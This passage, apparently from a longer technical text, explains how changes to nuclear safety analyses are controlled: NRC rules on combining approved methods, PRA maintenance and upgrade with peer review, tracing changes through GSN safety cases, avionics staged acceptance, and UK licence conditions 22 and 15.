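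The test in section 50.59 compares results for the same plant conditions, and a combination may behave differently when those conditions change. Suppose an existing method gives a containment pressure of 45 psig against a limit of 50, and a new combination gives 46. The change is conservative, so the owner adopts the combination without approval. Later the owner modifies the plant. The old method would now have given 51 psig, but the combination gives 49 because its errors cancel differently under the new conditions. The owner compares 49 with the limit and, if the modification meets none of the other criteria, goes ahead without a review. The owner can guard against this by comparing the two methods over the whole range of conditions the plant might reach before adopting the new one.

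So far A has passed its result to B and received nothing back. In some calculations each affects the other. In a water-cooled reactor, for instance, the power affects the density of the coolant, and the density affects the power. Suppose A's result changes by a for each unit change in B's, and B's result changes by b for each unit change in A's. An error e in A then becomes

e / (1 − ab)

in the combined calculation, as long as ab is less than 1 and the responses are roughly linear. If ab is 0.5, coupling doubles the error. If ab is −0.5, the error shrinks by a third. Engineers who test A with measured values in place of B's results will find e, but they will learn nothing about the feedback. They need tests in which both processes run together.

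### Rules on mixing approved methods

Section 50.59 doesn't mention combinations, so it leaves open whether a mixture counts as a changed element or as a switch to another method. Industry guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute settles this by treating a mixture of parts from new and existing methods as a revision, which has to pass the test for changed elements.

Under the guidance, the owner may mix methods without prior approval if the results are conservative or essentially the same. Otherwise the owner needs an amendment, even though the NRC has approved each part separately.

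Suppose a plant's existing method gives 45 psig against the limit of 50. A complete approved method from vendor X gives 41, and one from vendor Y gives 43. The owner may adopt either in full without a new review if it fits the plant. If the owner instead combines X's flow model with Y's heat-transfer formula and gets 42, the owner needs approval. Although 42 is more pessimistic than X's 41, reviewers have examined X's whole calculation but not the combination.

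The order of the steps can change this outcome. The owner could first adopt X's method in full, which gives 41 psig, and describe it in the safety analysis report. Replacing its heat-transfer formula with Y's would then raise the result to 42 psig, which counts as conservative. The owner would end up with the same mixture without a review. This has some justification, since the mixture is more pessimistic than a method the NRC has approved, at least for this result. But neither the approval of X's method nor the comparison of the two pressures shows whether Y's formula works with X's flow model.

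The explanatory text in the NRC's 1999 notice of the rule clearly permits a complete switch from one vendor's method to another's. In its example, an owner switches to another vendor's method for analysing an accident other than a loss of coolant. The owner needs no further approval because the NRC has approved the new method generically for that accident and that type of reactor, such as a pressurised-water reactor with two coolant loops, and the owner observes all the restrictions. The example closest to a mixture, on pipe damping, concerns a single value that an approved method allows only with its other assumptions. None of the notice's five examples on methods covers an analysis assembled from two approved methods.

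The NRC's inspection manual repeats the vendor and damping examples, and its section on this criterion also gives no instructions for mixtures of methods. An inspector who finds such a mixture has to apply the general definition of a departure or consult the industry's guidance.

Regulatory Guide 1.203 and section 15.0.2 of the NRC's Standard Review Plan cover a different situation, in which a developer submits a method to the NRC. They allow the developer to join existing programs, and reviewers may examine only the new material if the earlier approval still holds. In a combination of approved methods, the new material is mainly the connection between them, so such a review should concentrate on the four premises. The developer also has to support the complete model with integral tests, which separate approvals do not replace.

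Section 15.0.2 dates from 2005, after the NRC reviewed the ABB correlations in VIPRE-01. In its 2004 draft, the NRC acknowledged that no specific regulatory requirements governed its review of additions to topical reports. The staff relied on internal office instructions and the technical merit of Westinghouse's case.

### One owner's code and several vendors' formulas

Dominion, which runs the Surry and North Anna plants in Virginia, uses its own version of the code, VIPRE-D, with correlations from several vendors. It has therefore had to justify such combinations repeatedly.

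Dominion qualifies each "code/correlation pair" as a unit. For the ABB-NV correlation, it used VIPRE-D to simulate the experiments that Combustion Engineering and Westinghouse had used. It looked for outliers and tested whether the data were normally distributed and whether results from different experiments could belong to one population. These checks determined which statistical method it used to set the limit for the pair. Dominion notes that this work meets one of the requirements in the NRC's evaluation of VIPRE-01, so the code's approval already required users to justify a new pairing.

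By then Combustion Engineering had licensed ABB-NV for its own fuel, and Westinghouse had put it into VIPRE-01 for the same fuel and later extended it to Westinghouse designs. Dominion then brought it into VIPRE-D. The limit stayed at 1.13 through Westinghouse's changes, but this was established again each time, and the limit could have changed.

Dominion also combines correlations within a single analysis. Its main correlation covers the part of the core where grids with small vanes mix the coolant. ABB-NV covers the part below the first of these grids, and a related formula called WLOP applies when the pressure and flow are low. Each pair has its own limit, so a ratio of 1.25 can represent different margins in different places. One of the NRC's conditions requires ABB-NV and WLOP to use the main correlation's adjustment for uneven power along the rod, which helps keep the calculation consistent.

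Regulators can also add a restriction when an approved correlation is used in another code. The NRC's *Forwards safety evaluation supporting use of Topical Rept VEP-NE-3* (2020), a catalogue entry for an earlier review, records that the staff accepted Westinghouse's WRB-1 correlation in the COBRA code at Dominion's Virginia utility, provided the grids holding the rods were at least 13 inches apart.

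After a pair is approved generically, a plant may still need further approval. Dominion also has a statistical method that produces a plant-specific DNBR limit. According to its application to the NRC for North Anna, a plant using this method needs approval of the limit for the relevant pair. In a letter to the NRC about the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin, the owner classed this limit as a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material. Section 50.59 requires approval to raise or lower such a limit. The Nuclear Energy Institute instead applies the criterion on barriers to a new DNBR limit for a new fuel design, and the criterion on methods to a new correlation or limit when the fuel design stays the same.

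At North Anna, the NRC's licence amendments allowed calculations for a Westinghouse fuel design with two named pairs, VIPRE-D with WRB-2M and VIPRE-D with W-3. The staff also expected Dominion to remove references to reports by AREVA, another fuel vendor, that Dominion no longer used to set the core's operating limits. Removing them has some value for safety, because a later engineer who saw an old vendor's methods still listed could assume that they may be mixed with the new ones.

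### The case for easier combination

The number of possible pairings grows faster than the number of methods. Four codes and six correlations are ten methods, but pairing each code with each correlation gives 24 combinations. If the NRC examined each combination as thoroughly as it examined the individual methods, it would spend most of its effort on combinations, many of them unremarkable.

The NRC's reviews of Dominion Energy's requests show how long the delay can be. According to Dominion's *Request for Approval of Appendix E of Fleet Report DOM-NAF-2*, the company began submitting its report on VIPRE-D and the first two appendices in September 2004. Brackmann (2010), in *Reactor Core Thermal-Hydraulics Using the VIPRE-D Computer Code*, dates the NRC's evaluation to April 2006, about 18 months later. Removing one restriction on the WRB-1 correlation took almost ten months, from August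 2009 to June 2010, according to a later letter from Dominion to the NRC. In February 2021 the company asked for approval to use a correlation by the fuel vendor Framatome in VIPRE-D, and it was still sending supplementary information a year later. The NRC's evaluation of that request was generic, so Dominion still had to apply separately for each plant.

Some of that time went to necessary questions. But a long review also delays any safety benefit and costs the owner money, because the plant continues to use the older method. Dominion wanted to use ABB-NV and WLOP for the fuel at North Anna and Surry because they predict the critical heat flux more accurately than the W-3 correlation it had used before, and the NRC described the purpose the same way in its evaluation. An owner who expects a long review may decide not to request a moderate improvement in accuracy.

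Dominion reduces the work by describing the code in one report and qualifying a correlation, or a small group of them, in each appendix, so reviewers need not review the code again each time. The evidence is also fairly cheap, since the analysts rerun existing experiments without building new test bundles.

The NRC could go further and approve the qualification procedure itself. An owner would rerun the complete set of experiments, calculate the new limit with agreed statistics, and use the higher of the old and new limits. The owner could then use the pair without a separate review, keeping the records for inspection, if the calculation stayed within the range of the data and the owner kept the same modelling rules. The 2004 draft came close to this position by treating Westinghouse's work as a matter of user qualification.

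This seems a reasonable arrangement for a correlation in a subchannel code. The code passes a few quantities in one direction, and the experiments measure the final result, so a rerun tests the whole chain. Using the higher limit prevents the owner from gaining margin by changing the limit. A new code could still raise the calculated ratio, so an agreed procedure would have to check that too.

This approach is harder to defend when the old experiments don't include the relevant interaction. When a plant changes fuel vendor, for example, it normally replaces the fuel in stages, so assemblies of both designs sit side by side for a time. If one design resists the flow more, coolant moves across to the other. All the experiments behind ABB-NV used grids without mixing vanes, so rerunning them could not show how the coolant divides between an assembly with vanes and a neighbour without them. The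 owner would need to test the flow through the two designs together, or apply a penalty to the limit large enough to cover the possible results.

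## Revising risk models: maintenance, upgrade and peer review

The methods described so far calculate what happens in an accident that the analyst has specified. A probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA, estimates how often accidents happen and how severe they are. Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years on average. All its emergency generators then fail in one case in 1,000, and the operators fail to restore power in time in one case in 10. The frequency of core damage from this sequence is

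0.05 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000005 per year

or once in 200,000 years. Adding up all such sequences gives the plant's core damage frequency. Owners use these results to support requests to the NRC, for example to change how often they inspect pipes or how long a pump may stay out of service.

The NRC approves a frozen version of an evaluation model, but a frozen PRA would soon be wrong because it has to represent the plant as it is built and run. Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.200, the NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), gives three reasons a risk estimate may change over time: new operating data may change the estimated reliability of equipment, the owner may alter the plant or its procedures, and analysts may find better methods. The NRC's own risk study of a reference plant used information from 2012, so staff had to evaluate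 the risk again to reflect newer pump seals and the possible effect of portable emergency equipment.

The kind of change an owner makes to a PRA determines whether it needs outside review, whereas the 50 °F test for loss-of-coolant models measures how far the result has moved. Owners with a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must upgrade their PRA every four years. If every shift in the result also needed outside review, they would be penalised for keeping their models accurate.

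### Maintenance and upgrade

ASME and the American Nuclear Society publish the standard that US owners use for PRAs. It sets out what a PRA must include but not how to carry one out. Regulatory Guide 1.200 endorses the 2009 edition with some exceptions. If a PRA meets the standard and independent engineers have reviewed it, NRC staff don't examine it in depth for each application. They concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns.

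A change to a PRA is an upgrade if it does any of the following:

- it uses a method that the reviewed PRA had not used before;
- it uses an existing method in a different context;
- it makes a detailed requirement of the standard apply that did not apply before.

Any other change is maintenance and needs no peer review. The definitions come from a report by the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group. According to a table by Sandia National Laboratories, the NRC had no objection to the standard's own definitions in Revision 2 of the guide, but replaced them with the Owners Group's in Revision 3.

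The definition doesn't include the size of the effect. The NRC reasons that peer reviewers have already examined the methods in the PRA and that the owner has shown it can apply them. Neither is true of a method that is new to the plant. This resembles how the agency lets owners qualify to run an approved code, where the main worry was also the user's competence.

The NRC's *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), published for comment in August, would supplement the existing guidance on how staff review PRAs and other systematic risk evaluations. That month, the NRC (2026) also reissued its companion guide for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, with minimal changes and still on a trial basis.

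### Classifying a change

Running five more years of pump records through the same statistical procedure is maintenance, even if the pump's failure rate doubles. Changing the procedure can require a review. For example, *Level 1 General PRA Methods*, a list kept by the US industry's Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), includes a 2019 method for turning the raw performance records of emergency diesel generators into failure rates. The method adds detail to the calculation and removes conservatism. It needs a review because EPRI classes it as a newly developed method.

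A plant's first fire model is clearly an upgrade, because a whole part of the standard applies for the first time. A new method of human reliability analysis, which estimates how often operators make mistakes, is also clearly an upgrade.

The disputed case is a plant applying a method it already uses for one hazard to another hazard. In May 2022 the owners' group sent the NRC a draft report of worked examples, with a covering letter by Powell (2022), *Transmittal of PWROG-20037-NP Revision 0-B*. *NRC PRA Comments on PWROG-20037-NP-B* (Lingam, 2022) gives the NRC staff's objection that readers could take such a change to be maintenance in every case. The staff said that the context can differ between hazards and that new requirements can apply as a result of the change. One of the examples was the analysis of operator errors after an earthquake.

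The staff's position seems right, for the same reason that an approval for one accident doesn't cover another. After an earthquake, operators may face many failures at once and find their usual route to a valve blocked, and a method developed for single equipment faults may not allow for either. The more lenient reading has some merit, because the same analysts would be using a method that reviewers have already checked. A second review would add little if the use were identical, but often it won't be. The staff's position does leave a lot to judgement, since the definition doesn't say how different a context has to be.

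The staff also asked the owners' group to explain in general terms when a new model of a reactor's main coolant pump seals counts as an upgrade, because the draft gave only examples. The group's *Transmittal of PWROG-20037-NP Revision 0 "PRA Upgrade/Maintenance and Newly Developed Methods Examples"* (2023) followed in June of the next year.

The owner decides whether a change is maintenance or an upgrade, and has an incentive to call it maintenance. The NRC relies on documentation as a safeguard. The owner keeps a history of all changes, which NRC staff can audit, and has to identify the upgrades when it submits an application.

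### The review that an upgrade triggers

The peer review must happen before the owner uses the upgraded model to support an application, and it covers only what the upgrade changed. The reviewers check whether the method is suitable, whether the analysts applied it correctly, and whether the assumptions and results are reasonable. Where plant layout matters, as it does for fires and floods, they also walk through the plant to confirm the inputs.

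Reviewers may not review work that they or their current immediate supervisor did or supervised. They need experience doing the kind of analysis under review, not just reviewing it, and they need to know the plant's design. Few people meet all these conditions. Reactor owners' groups developed the peer review process and have applied it for years, so the reviewers are independent of the analysis but not necessarily of the industry.

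The team records its criticisms as "facts and observations" and classes the more serious ones as findings. The owner can correct the model or its documentation and then have an independent team confirm that a finding is closed. NRC staff may observe the confirmation or audit the report. If a finding concerns one detailed requirement and leads to another focused review, that review must cover all the applicable requirements under the same general objective, because a fault in one may affect the others.

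The standard lets an owner use a PRA with open findings if the owner shows, for each application, that those findings do not matter. The owner can do this, for example, by varying the doubtful assumption and checking that the important accident sequences stay the same. This is reasonable for a finding about flooding when the application concerns something flooding can't affect. The argument is weaker when the owner has to use the criticised part of the model to show that the criticism is unimportant.

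### Methods that are new to everyone

Some methods are new to the whole industry as well as to the plant. A newly developed method either originates separately from accepted practice or fundamentally changes an accepted method. NRC staff told the agency's advisory committee that the treatment of such methods was the issue that made Revision 3 necessary.

The guide requires two reviews. The first, an acceptability review, examines the method itself and checks the supporting information in detail, where an ordinary peer review would take samples. The developers must close every finding before an owner may use the method in a PRA that supports a licensing application. If they can't, the NRC can review the method. The second review is done for each plant that adopts the method, and examines how the plant's analysts have applied it.

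A recent example concerns operator errors that are likely to occur together. If two errors with probabilities of 0.00093 and 0.035 were independent, the probability of both would be about 0.00003. But a crew that has misunderstood the situation may well make both, so analysts have to use a higher figure. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) HRA Dependency Methodology* (Gunter, Thornsbury and colleagues, 2026) describes a new way to calculate it. The new method groups actions that serve the same goal and adds a single event in which they all fail together, whereas the older one starts from one error and adjusts for the next, pair by pair.

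In the example, seven actions protect the seals of the main coolant pumps, and the crew has half an hour or less for each. The older method gives a joint probability between 0.000465 and 0.017, depending on the combination, while the new method gives 0.0005 for every combination. Because the existing models gave a negligible probability, the analysts used a recommended value for a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem and has less than an hour to recover, rather than the output of a detailed model of the crew.

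Peer reviewers examined the method in March 2026 and found no technical flaw that would rule it out. They made 11 findings and wanted a better documented technical basis and more testing for external hazards such as earthquakes. The request for documentation seems justified because much depends on one recommended number. Gunter and colleagues describe the method as ready for the industry to adopt and say that it stops a PRA from showing lower risk when equipment is removed. They were still working to close the findings, so owners could not yet rely on the method in licensing applications under the guide without going to the NRC. Two utilities were testing it in 2026 and planned to review their own use of it in 2027. The developers checked the method against the 2009 and 2024 editions of the standard.

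Lingam's comments suggest that an acceptability review would add little for methods the NRC has published in its technical reports. NRC staff would review such a method when an owner submits an application that uses it. Lingam also acknowledges that the effort would vary, partly because the method may not have been intended for a PRA.

### Adding up unequal estimates

A plant's total risk is the sum of the risks from internal faults, fires, earthquakes and other hazards. Separate teams often model these risks in different amounts of detail, which can make the sum misleading.

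Fire analysts, for example, usually start with a rough, cautious estimate for every possible fire and refine only the largest estimates. If 300 minor fires are each left at 10⁻⁷ per year, together they contribute 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year, although closer study might show that they contribute almost nothing. An earthquake estimate has a different weakness because it is a mean over many possible views of how often strong earthquakes occur. A figure of 1 × 10⁻⁵ may average many estimates near 10⁻⁶ with a few near 10⁻⁴.

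The table continues this invented example.

| Source of risk | Calculated, per year | After detailed study |
|---|---|---|
| Internal faults | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fire | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Earthquake | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

Overestimating the fire risk is safe if the owner only has to show that the total risk is below some limit, but not if the owner is comparing one risk with another. Suppose a new procedure would cut the risk from every fire by a quarter but add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk from internal faults. On the calculated figures, the fire risk falls by 10 × 10⁻⁶, so the procedure appears to reduce the total risk by 5 × 10⁻⁶. On the detailed figures, the fire risk falls by only 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, so the procedure increases the total risk by 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

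Caution in the fire model also distorts the ranking of components. One of the NRC's tests counts a component as significant if sequences involving its failure make up more than 0.5% of the risk. A pump that contributes 2 × 10⁻⁷, all through internal faults, falls below that threshold at 0.33% of the total calculated with the cautious fire model, but exceeds it at 0.67% of the total calculated with a detailed one. The pump's share of the risk from internal faults alone is 2%, which is a good reason to look at each hazard separately before adding them up.

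Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, analysts should identify the sources of uncertainty and their effects for each group of hazards, assess how conservative the rougher estimates may be, and vary the key assumptions singly and in logical combinations. The guide refers them to NUREG-1855, the NRC's guidance on uncertainty in PRAs, for details on how to identify and characterise the sources. The aim is for decision-makers to understand how the assumptions affect the particular result they are using. NUREG-1855 also covers bounding analyses, which can show that a hazard missing from the model could add no more than a certain amount of risk. An owner without such a bound may have to limit the proposed change to parts of the plant that the model covers.

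### Size of effect or kind of change

The table compares the PRA rule with a hypothetical size test that requires review whenever the relevant quantity changes by more than 10%. The operator-error example shows what a size test can miss.

| Change | Effect | Review under a 10% test? | Review under the PRA rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New operator-error method, lowest combination | 0.000465 to 0.0005, or +8% | No | Yes |
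| New operator-error method, highest combination | 0.017 to 0.0005, or −97% | Yes | Yes |
| New records double a pump's failure rate | +100% | Yes | No |
| First use of reasoning alone to rule out minor fires | None | No | Yes |

In the first row, two quite different methods happen to give nearly the same answer. Under a size test, an owner whose plant depended mainly on that combination could adopt the new method without outside review. A later change to the plant might make the other combination important, and the result would then depend on a method that no outsider had reviewed for that combination.

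The third row is the weak point of the PRA rule, because doubling a failure rate may affect decisions more than most new methods do, but doesn't require peer review. Mistakes in data can be large, as the miscopied pressure at Beaver Valley showed. The guide requires owners to consider the cumulative effect of changes between updates and to deal with any that would alter a decision, but owners do this themselves. A modest addition would be for an outside analyst to check the data whenever maintenance changes the total risk by more than a stated fraction or moves a component across the significance threshold. The analyst could check only the records and the arithmetic, since reviewers have already examined the method.

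The case in the last row takes effort without changing the result. The review's limited scope keeps that effort down, and an owner can reduce it further by reviewing several such changes together, as long as the owner doesn't use the changed parts of the model in an application before that review.

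## Tracing a change through a structured safety case

Engineers who revise an analysis also have to find every safety claim that relied on the old result. A single calculated temperature may support separate claims about a building, the instruments inside it and the operators who read them. Someone who corrects the figure in one chapter of a long safety report can easily miss it in others. This mistake is easier to avoid if the safety case is an explicit argument that links each claim to its evidence.

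Goal structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, represents such an argument as a diagram. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Arrows lead down from each goal to the narrower goals that support it, and finally to circles called solutions, which refer to evidence such as a calculation or a test report. Other shapes contain the reasoning used to divide a goal into narrower ones, the context in which a goal applies, and the argument's assumptions. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) explains that the goals usually come from a search for hazards, and that engineers must validate evidence before the goals connected to it count as satisfied.

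An engineer can read the diagram downwards to see what supports a claim, or upwards from a piece of evidence to see what depends on it. Change impact analysis means tracing which claims and evidence a change may have invalidated, and it mostly works upwards.

### Example: one temperature, two claims

In a hypothetical plant, the analysis of a steam pipe break inside the containment gives a peak temperature of 250 °F. Two claims cite this result. One is that the building's steel liner stays within its design temperature of 280 °F. The other is that the pressure sensors, which the manufacturer has tested up to 260 °F, keep working. The operators need those sensors to know when to start the water sprays.

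An engineer then corrects a formula in the analysis, and the peak rises to 268 °F.

| Claim | What it rests on | Peak of 250 °F | Peak of 268 °F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liner stays within its design temperature | Analysis, limit of 280 °F | Holds, margin 30 °F | Holds, margin 12 °F |
| The sensors keep working | Analysis, test up to 260 °F | Holds, margin 10 °F | Unsupported, 8 °F beyond the test |
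| The operators start the sprays in time | Claim about the sensors | Holds | Unsupported |
| The plant contains the accident | Claims about the liner and the sprays | Holds | Unsupported |

The claim about the sprays doesn't mention temperature, so a search for the old figure would not find it. The engineer finds it by following the arrow up from the sensors.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and the sensors may well work at 268 °F. The owner could test them at a higher temperature, shield them or replace them. But replacing them can require a second trace. If the new sensors withstand 300 °F but respond four seconds more slowly, the engineer has to check whether the operators still have enough time.

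The upward trace can safely stop at the liner claim, which still holds, only if nothing above it relied on more than the claim itself. If the owner had set aside 20 °F of the old margin for a planned increase in the reactor's power, that plan no longer works, even though the liner is still within its limit.

### Checking versions automatically

Developers traditionally do this tracing by hand. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed adding information to the GSN diagram so that a program could do part of it. Wherever a goal or context refers to a design document, the authors of the safety case add the document's version number. They also label each piece of evidence with its own version number, the stage of development it comes from, any clause of a safety standard that requires it, and an "input manifest". The manifest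 lists the inputs that engineers used to produce the evidence, each with its version:

m = {(a<sub>1</sub>, v<sub>1</sub>), …, (a<sub>n</sub>, v<sub>n</sub>)}

The program flags the evidence as out of date if another part of the argument refers to a version of input a<sub>i</sub> later than v<sub>i</sub>. A second check looks for two versions of the same evidence in one argument. A third takes an input known to have changed and searches for every manifest that lists an old version.

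Jaradat and Graydon illustrate the method with a system that estimates the fuel level in a heavy road vehicle. Running out of fuel is dangerous because the engine also powers the steering and brakes. The software has five threads, or parallel tasks, and an automated analysis of its design has shown that they cannot livelock, meaning keep running without making progress. An engineer then merges the thread that estimates the fuel level into the one that issues the warning, and updates the design's version number in the part of the argument about what the threads do. The manifest for the livelock analysis still lists the old version, so the program can flag the analysis. It can also flag a goal that refers to the old design and may describe a thread that no longer exists.

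The check works only if the engineer has updated at least one version number. It also doesn't distinguish an important change from a corrected spelling mistake, since both produce a new version.

In the invented plant, the method would flag the containment analysis once the corrected formula had a new version number, but not the sensor test, because none of the test's own inputs changed. The test report would be up to date but no longer adequate, and an engineer would discover this only by comparing 268 °F with 260 °F.

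Evidence often depends on other evidence. For example, engineers may test a component to measure how long it lasts, use the result in a study of how parts fail, and use that study to estimate the reliability of the whole system. With a manifest for each step, a program could follow the chain back to the original test. Jaradat and Graydon acknowledge that tracking versions is not new, since programmers' build tools already use it to find out-of-date files. Their contribution was to apply it to safety arguments, and they left building and testing the checks to future work.

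### Following dependencies

Later methods start from a model of the system as well as the safety case. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* describes one such method, GSN-IA, which takes the old and new system models, a record of their differences, the existing safety case, and a map that connects parts of the system to parts of the argument. The algorithm traces how the change spreads within the system, then uses the map to find the affected parts of the safety case. It can then follow only the direct dependencies of those parts, or continue until it has found all the indirect ones too.

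In the containment example, the direct search from the analysis finds the claims about the liner and the sensors. The full search also finds the sprays and the top claim. Every part of a safety case supports the top claim, so a full search always reaches it, however trivial the change. To be useful, the output has to distinguish claims that an engineer must rewrite from those that need only a quick check.

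*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) describes a similar approach, which produces a copy of the safety case with the effects of the change marked on it. The aim is to reuse as much of the old case as is sound. Many of its developers' proposed improvements are to the links between the system, the safety case and the relevant standard, because vague links produce false alarms. For example, a link from "cooling system" to a claim flags that claim whenever any part of the cooling system changes.

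Other researchers have tried recognising patterns in the argument's structure, processing its text, and training machine-learning models on records of how earlier safety cases developed. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) surveys these methods and describes limits in two that use recorded links. Engineers using the method by Annable and colleagues must remove false alarms by hand, and the method by Cârlan and colleagues works only with a particular template for machine-learning components. The paper's own method handles families of related products and defines the meaning of each argument template formally, so that a program can check more than whether two boxes are connected, but engineers must first write the argument in a formal template.

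Engineers can judge such a tool by the share of flagged elements that need revision and the share of affected elements that it flags. Suppose a change affects 15 of the 300 elements in a safety case. One tool flags 120 elements, including all 15. Another flags 30, including 14 of the 15. The second raises far fewer false alarms and saves 90 checks, but the element it misses could be the claim about the sensors. For a high-consequence system, the first tool is probably better unless engineers get so used to false alarms that they stop checking carefully.

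Industry practice lags behind this research. *ACCESS* (2024) cites a study that found engineers mostly manage the effects of changes on safety cases by hand, sometimes without any record of dependencies. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a company whose industrial control system has evolved since the 1980s and contains over a million lines of code. Its engineers must analyse every change to the source code before making it. They fill in a form with details such as whether the problem is safety-critical, how the change affects the system's general functions, and which tests to rerun. The completed forms are a crucial part of the safety case the company presents to an outside assessor.

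### Dependencies that nobody recorded

A trace can find a dependency only if somebody recorded it. Suppose the engineer who chose the insulation for the containment's electrical cables copied the figure of 250 °F into a spreadsheet without linking it to the analysis. The insulation may fail at 265 °F, but no arrow leads from the analysis to the cables, so even a perfect algorithm would list the cables as unaffected. The diagram may even make the omission harder to find, because people may stop searching when a trace looks complete.

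Engineers can partly compensate by searching for the old number in other documents, inspecting the plant, and asking the people who run it what else depends on the changed part. They can also repeat the search for hazards on the changed system, which doesn't depend on the links in the old argument. Repeating the search takes much more work than following those links, so it is easier to justify for changes that bring new energy sources, fluids or connections into the plant than for a corrected constant.

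### Modules and contracts

A large safety case may have too many dependencies to follow, even when they are recorded. A modular safety case divides the argument into modules, usually one for each major subsystem. Each module lists its guarantees to the others and its assumptions about them. A contract between two modules records which guarantee satisfies which assumption. If a change to a module leaves its guarantees and assumptions intact, engineers need to re-examine only that module.

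For instance, the safety case for a control room might have one module for the cooling system and another for the computers. The cooling module guarantees a room temperature of at most 95 °F, assuming the computers give off no more than 5 kW of heat. The computer module guarantees correct operation, assuming the room stays at or below 95 °F, and it lists a heat output of 4.2 kW. If the owner installs new computers that give off 4.8 kW, the contract still holds and the cooling module needs no new review. If the new computers give off 5.5 kW, the contract fails and engineers have to review both modules.

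The two modules also depend on each other. If the computers' fans speed up in a hot room, their heat output stays below 5 kW only while the cooling works, and the cooling works only while the output stays below 5 kW. Each guarantee holds if the other does, but that doesn't establish either one. The engineers need a starting point, such as a room at 70 °F with the computers giving off 4 kW, and evidence that the cooling responds faster than the heat can build up. Testing each module separately wouldn't provide that evidence, for the same reason that it misses feedback between two calculations.

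A contract covers only the properties that the engineers who wrote it thought of. The control room contract covers heat, but it may omit vibration from the cooling fans or water dripping from a pipe above the computers. Some methods in the 2025 survey use contracts for one specific safety property, which makes automatic checking easier but leaves other interactions to other checks. Because contracts reduce the number of dependencies that engineers have to follow, it matters more that the remaining ones are the right ones.

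### Staged acceptance in avionics

Aircraft makers face the same problem in a more physical form. On older aircraft, each electronic function normally had its own box. In integrated modular avionics, several functions share processors, memory and data networks, which saves weight and wiring. But a fault in one program could then disturb an unrelated one. The operating system therefore partitions the programs, giving each its own area of memory and fixed slots of processor time.

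DO-297, guidance that the US aviation standards body RTCA published in 2005, lets aviation authorities accept such a system in stages. They first accept a module, such as a processor with its operating system, and then each application, such as the navigation software. Another project can reuse the evidence from these acceptances. The whole system needs its own acceptance once the applications run together on the shared modules, and installing it in the aircraft is a further stage. Changing a module or application and reusing one elsewhere are separate tasks in the guidance, each with its own requirements.

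Acceptance of the whole system can catch timing problems that each team's own tests would miss. For example, a processor might repeat a 50-millisecond cycle, with 20 milliseconds for navigation, 10 for the fuel display, 15 for cabin pressure and 5 spare. If a new version of the navigation software needs 24 milliseconds, the total of 49 still fits. But the fuel display's slot may now begin 4 milliseconds later, so it may read a sensor value from the previous cycle. The navigation team would not find this by testing navigation, and the fuel team would have no reason to test because its software hasn't changed.

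Sharing hardware also means that a single failure can affect several applications. If a processor fails, the crew may lose navigation, the fuel display and cabin pressure at the same time. They might be able to handle any one of these losses, but not all three together. Only someone who examines the assembled system in a particular aircraft can judge whether the combined loss is tolerable.

Staged acceptance thus reduces repeated work without treating earlier acceptances as proof that the parts work together. If the partitioning is sound, engineers can limit retesting to the changed application and its connections. Otherwise, a change to one application may affect any other, and the earlier acceptances save little work.

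### How UK nuclear sites grade changes

UK nuclear regulation relies on the site's operator, the licensee, to classify each change and arrange the right amount of review. *LC22*, inspection guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) dated April 2026, gives the current text of licence condition 22. The licensee must control any modification that may affect safety, classify it by safety significance, and document why it is safe. The licence defines "modification" to include alterations to safety cases, so the condition covers a revised analysis as well as a physical change such as a new pump.

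The guidance gives inspectors four illustrative categories, though each licensee writes its own scheme.

| Category | If the change is badly conceived or carried out | Role of ONR |
|---|---|---|
| 1/A | Could substantially increase radiological risk, for example with a dose of more than 5 mSv off the site | Usually approves it beforehand |
| 2/B | Could cause a significant but less serious increase, mainly on the site | Is informed |
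| 3/C | Could not lead to a significant increase in risk | Not normally involved |
| 4/D | Could not affect nuclear safety | No role specified |

A person in the UK receives a dose of roughly 5 mSv from natural sources in two years. The licensee normally classifies the change as if no safety system would limit the consequences. Changes in the higher categories also need independent assessment and go to the site's nuclear safety committee.

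Under the US test for changing one element of a method, an owner may, without NRC approval, adopt a formula that raises the calculated containment pressure towards its limit. A UK licensee has to consider what could happen if the new formula were wrong. Because the containment protects people outside the site, the change might belong in the highest category even though it makes the plant look worse. The UK approach can catch a mistaken change that looks pessimistic. But it depends on judging how severe a hypothetical mistake would be, and the licensee makes that judgement first and would benefit from a lower category.

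ONR expects inspectors to look for that weakness. They sample open modifications, check their categories, and check that the licensee has not split a major change into several minor ones. A series of related changes may need a "master" proposal that covers their overall effect. Licensees must also assess how a change affects neighbouring safety cases, keep a register of current and planned modifications, and prevent conflicting ones from going ahead at the same time. Inspectors also look at combined effects, including a single cause that could disable several systems.

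These steps follow a proposed change. Equipment also ages and standards improve without one, so licence condition 15 requires periodic review of the whole safety case. According to ONR's December 2025 guidance, *LC 15*, a licensee might combine short reviews, such as annual ones, with a full review every 10 years and an extra review after an incident. Reviewers must consider ageing, operating experience, changes in standards and all modifications since the last review. They compare the plant with current standards for new plants, and the licensee must make any reasonably practicable improvement.

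In a full review, engineers can find dependencies that individual change reviews missed and notice a long series of small shifts in the same direction. But 10 years is a long time for a hazard to remain undetected, so the full review can't replace the examination of each change.

### Resubmission offshore

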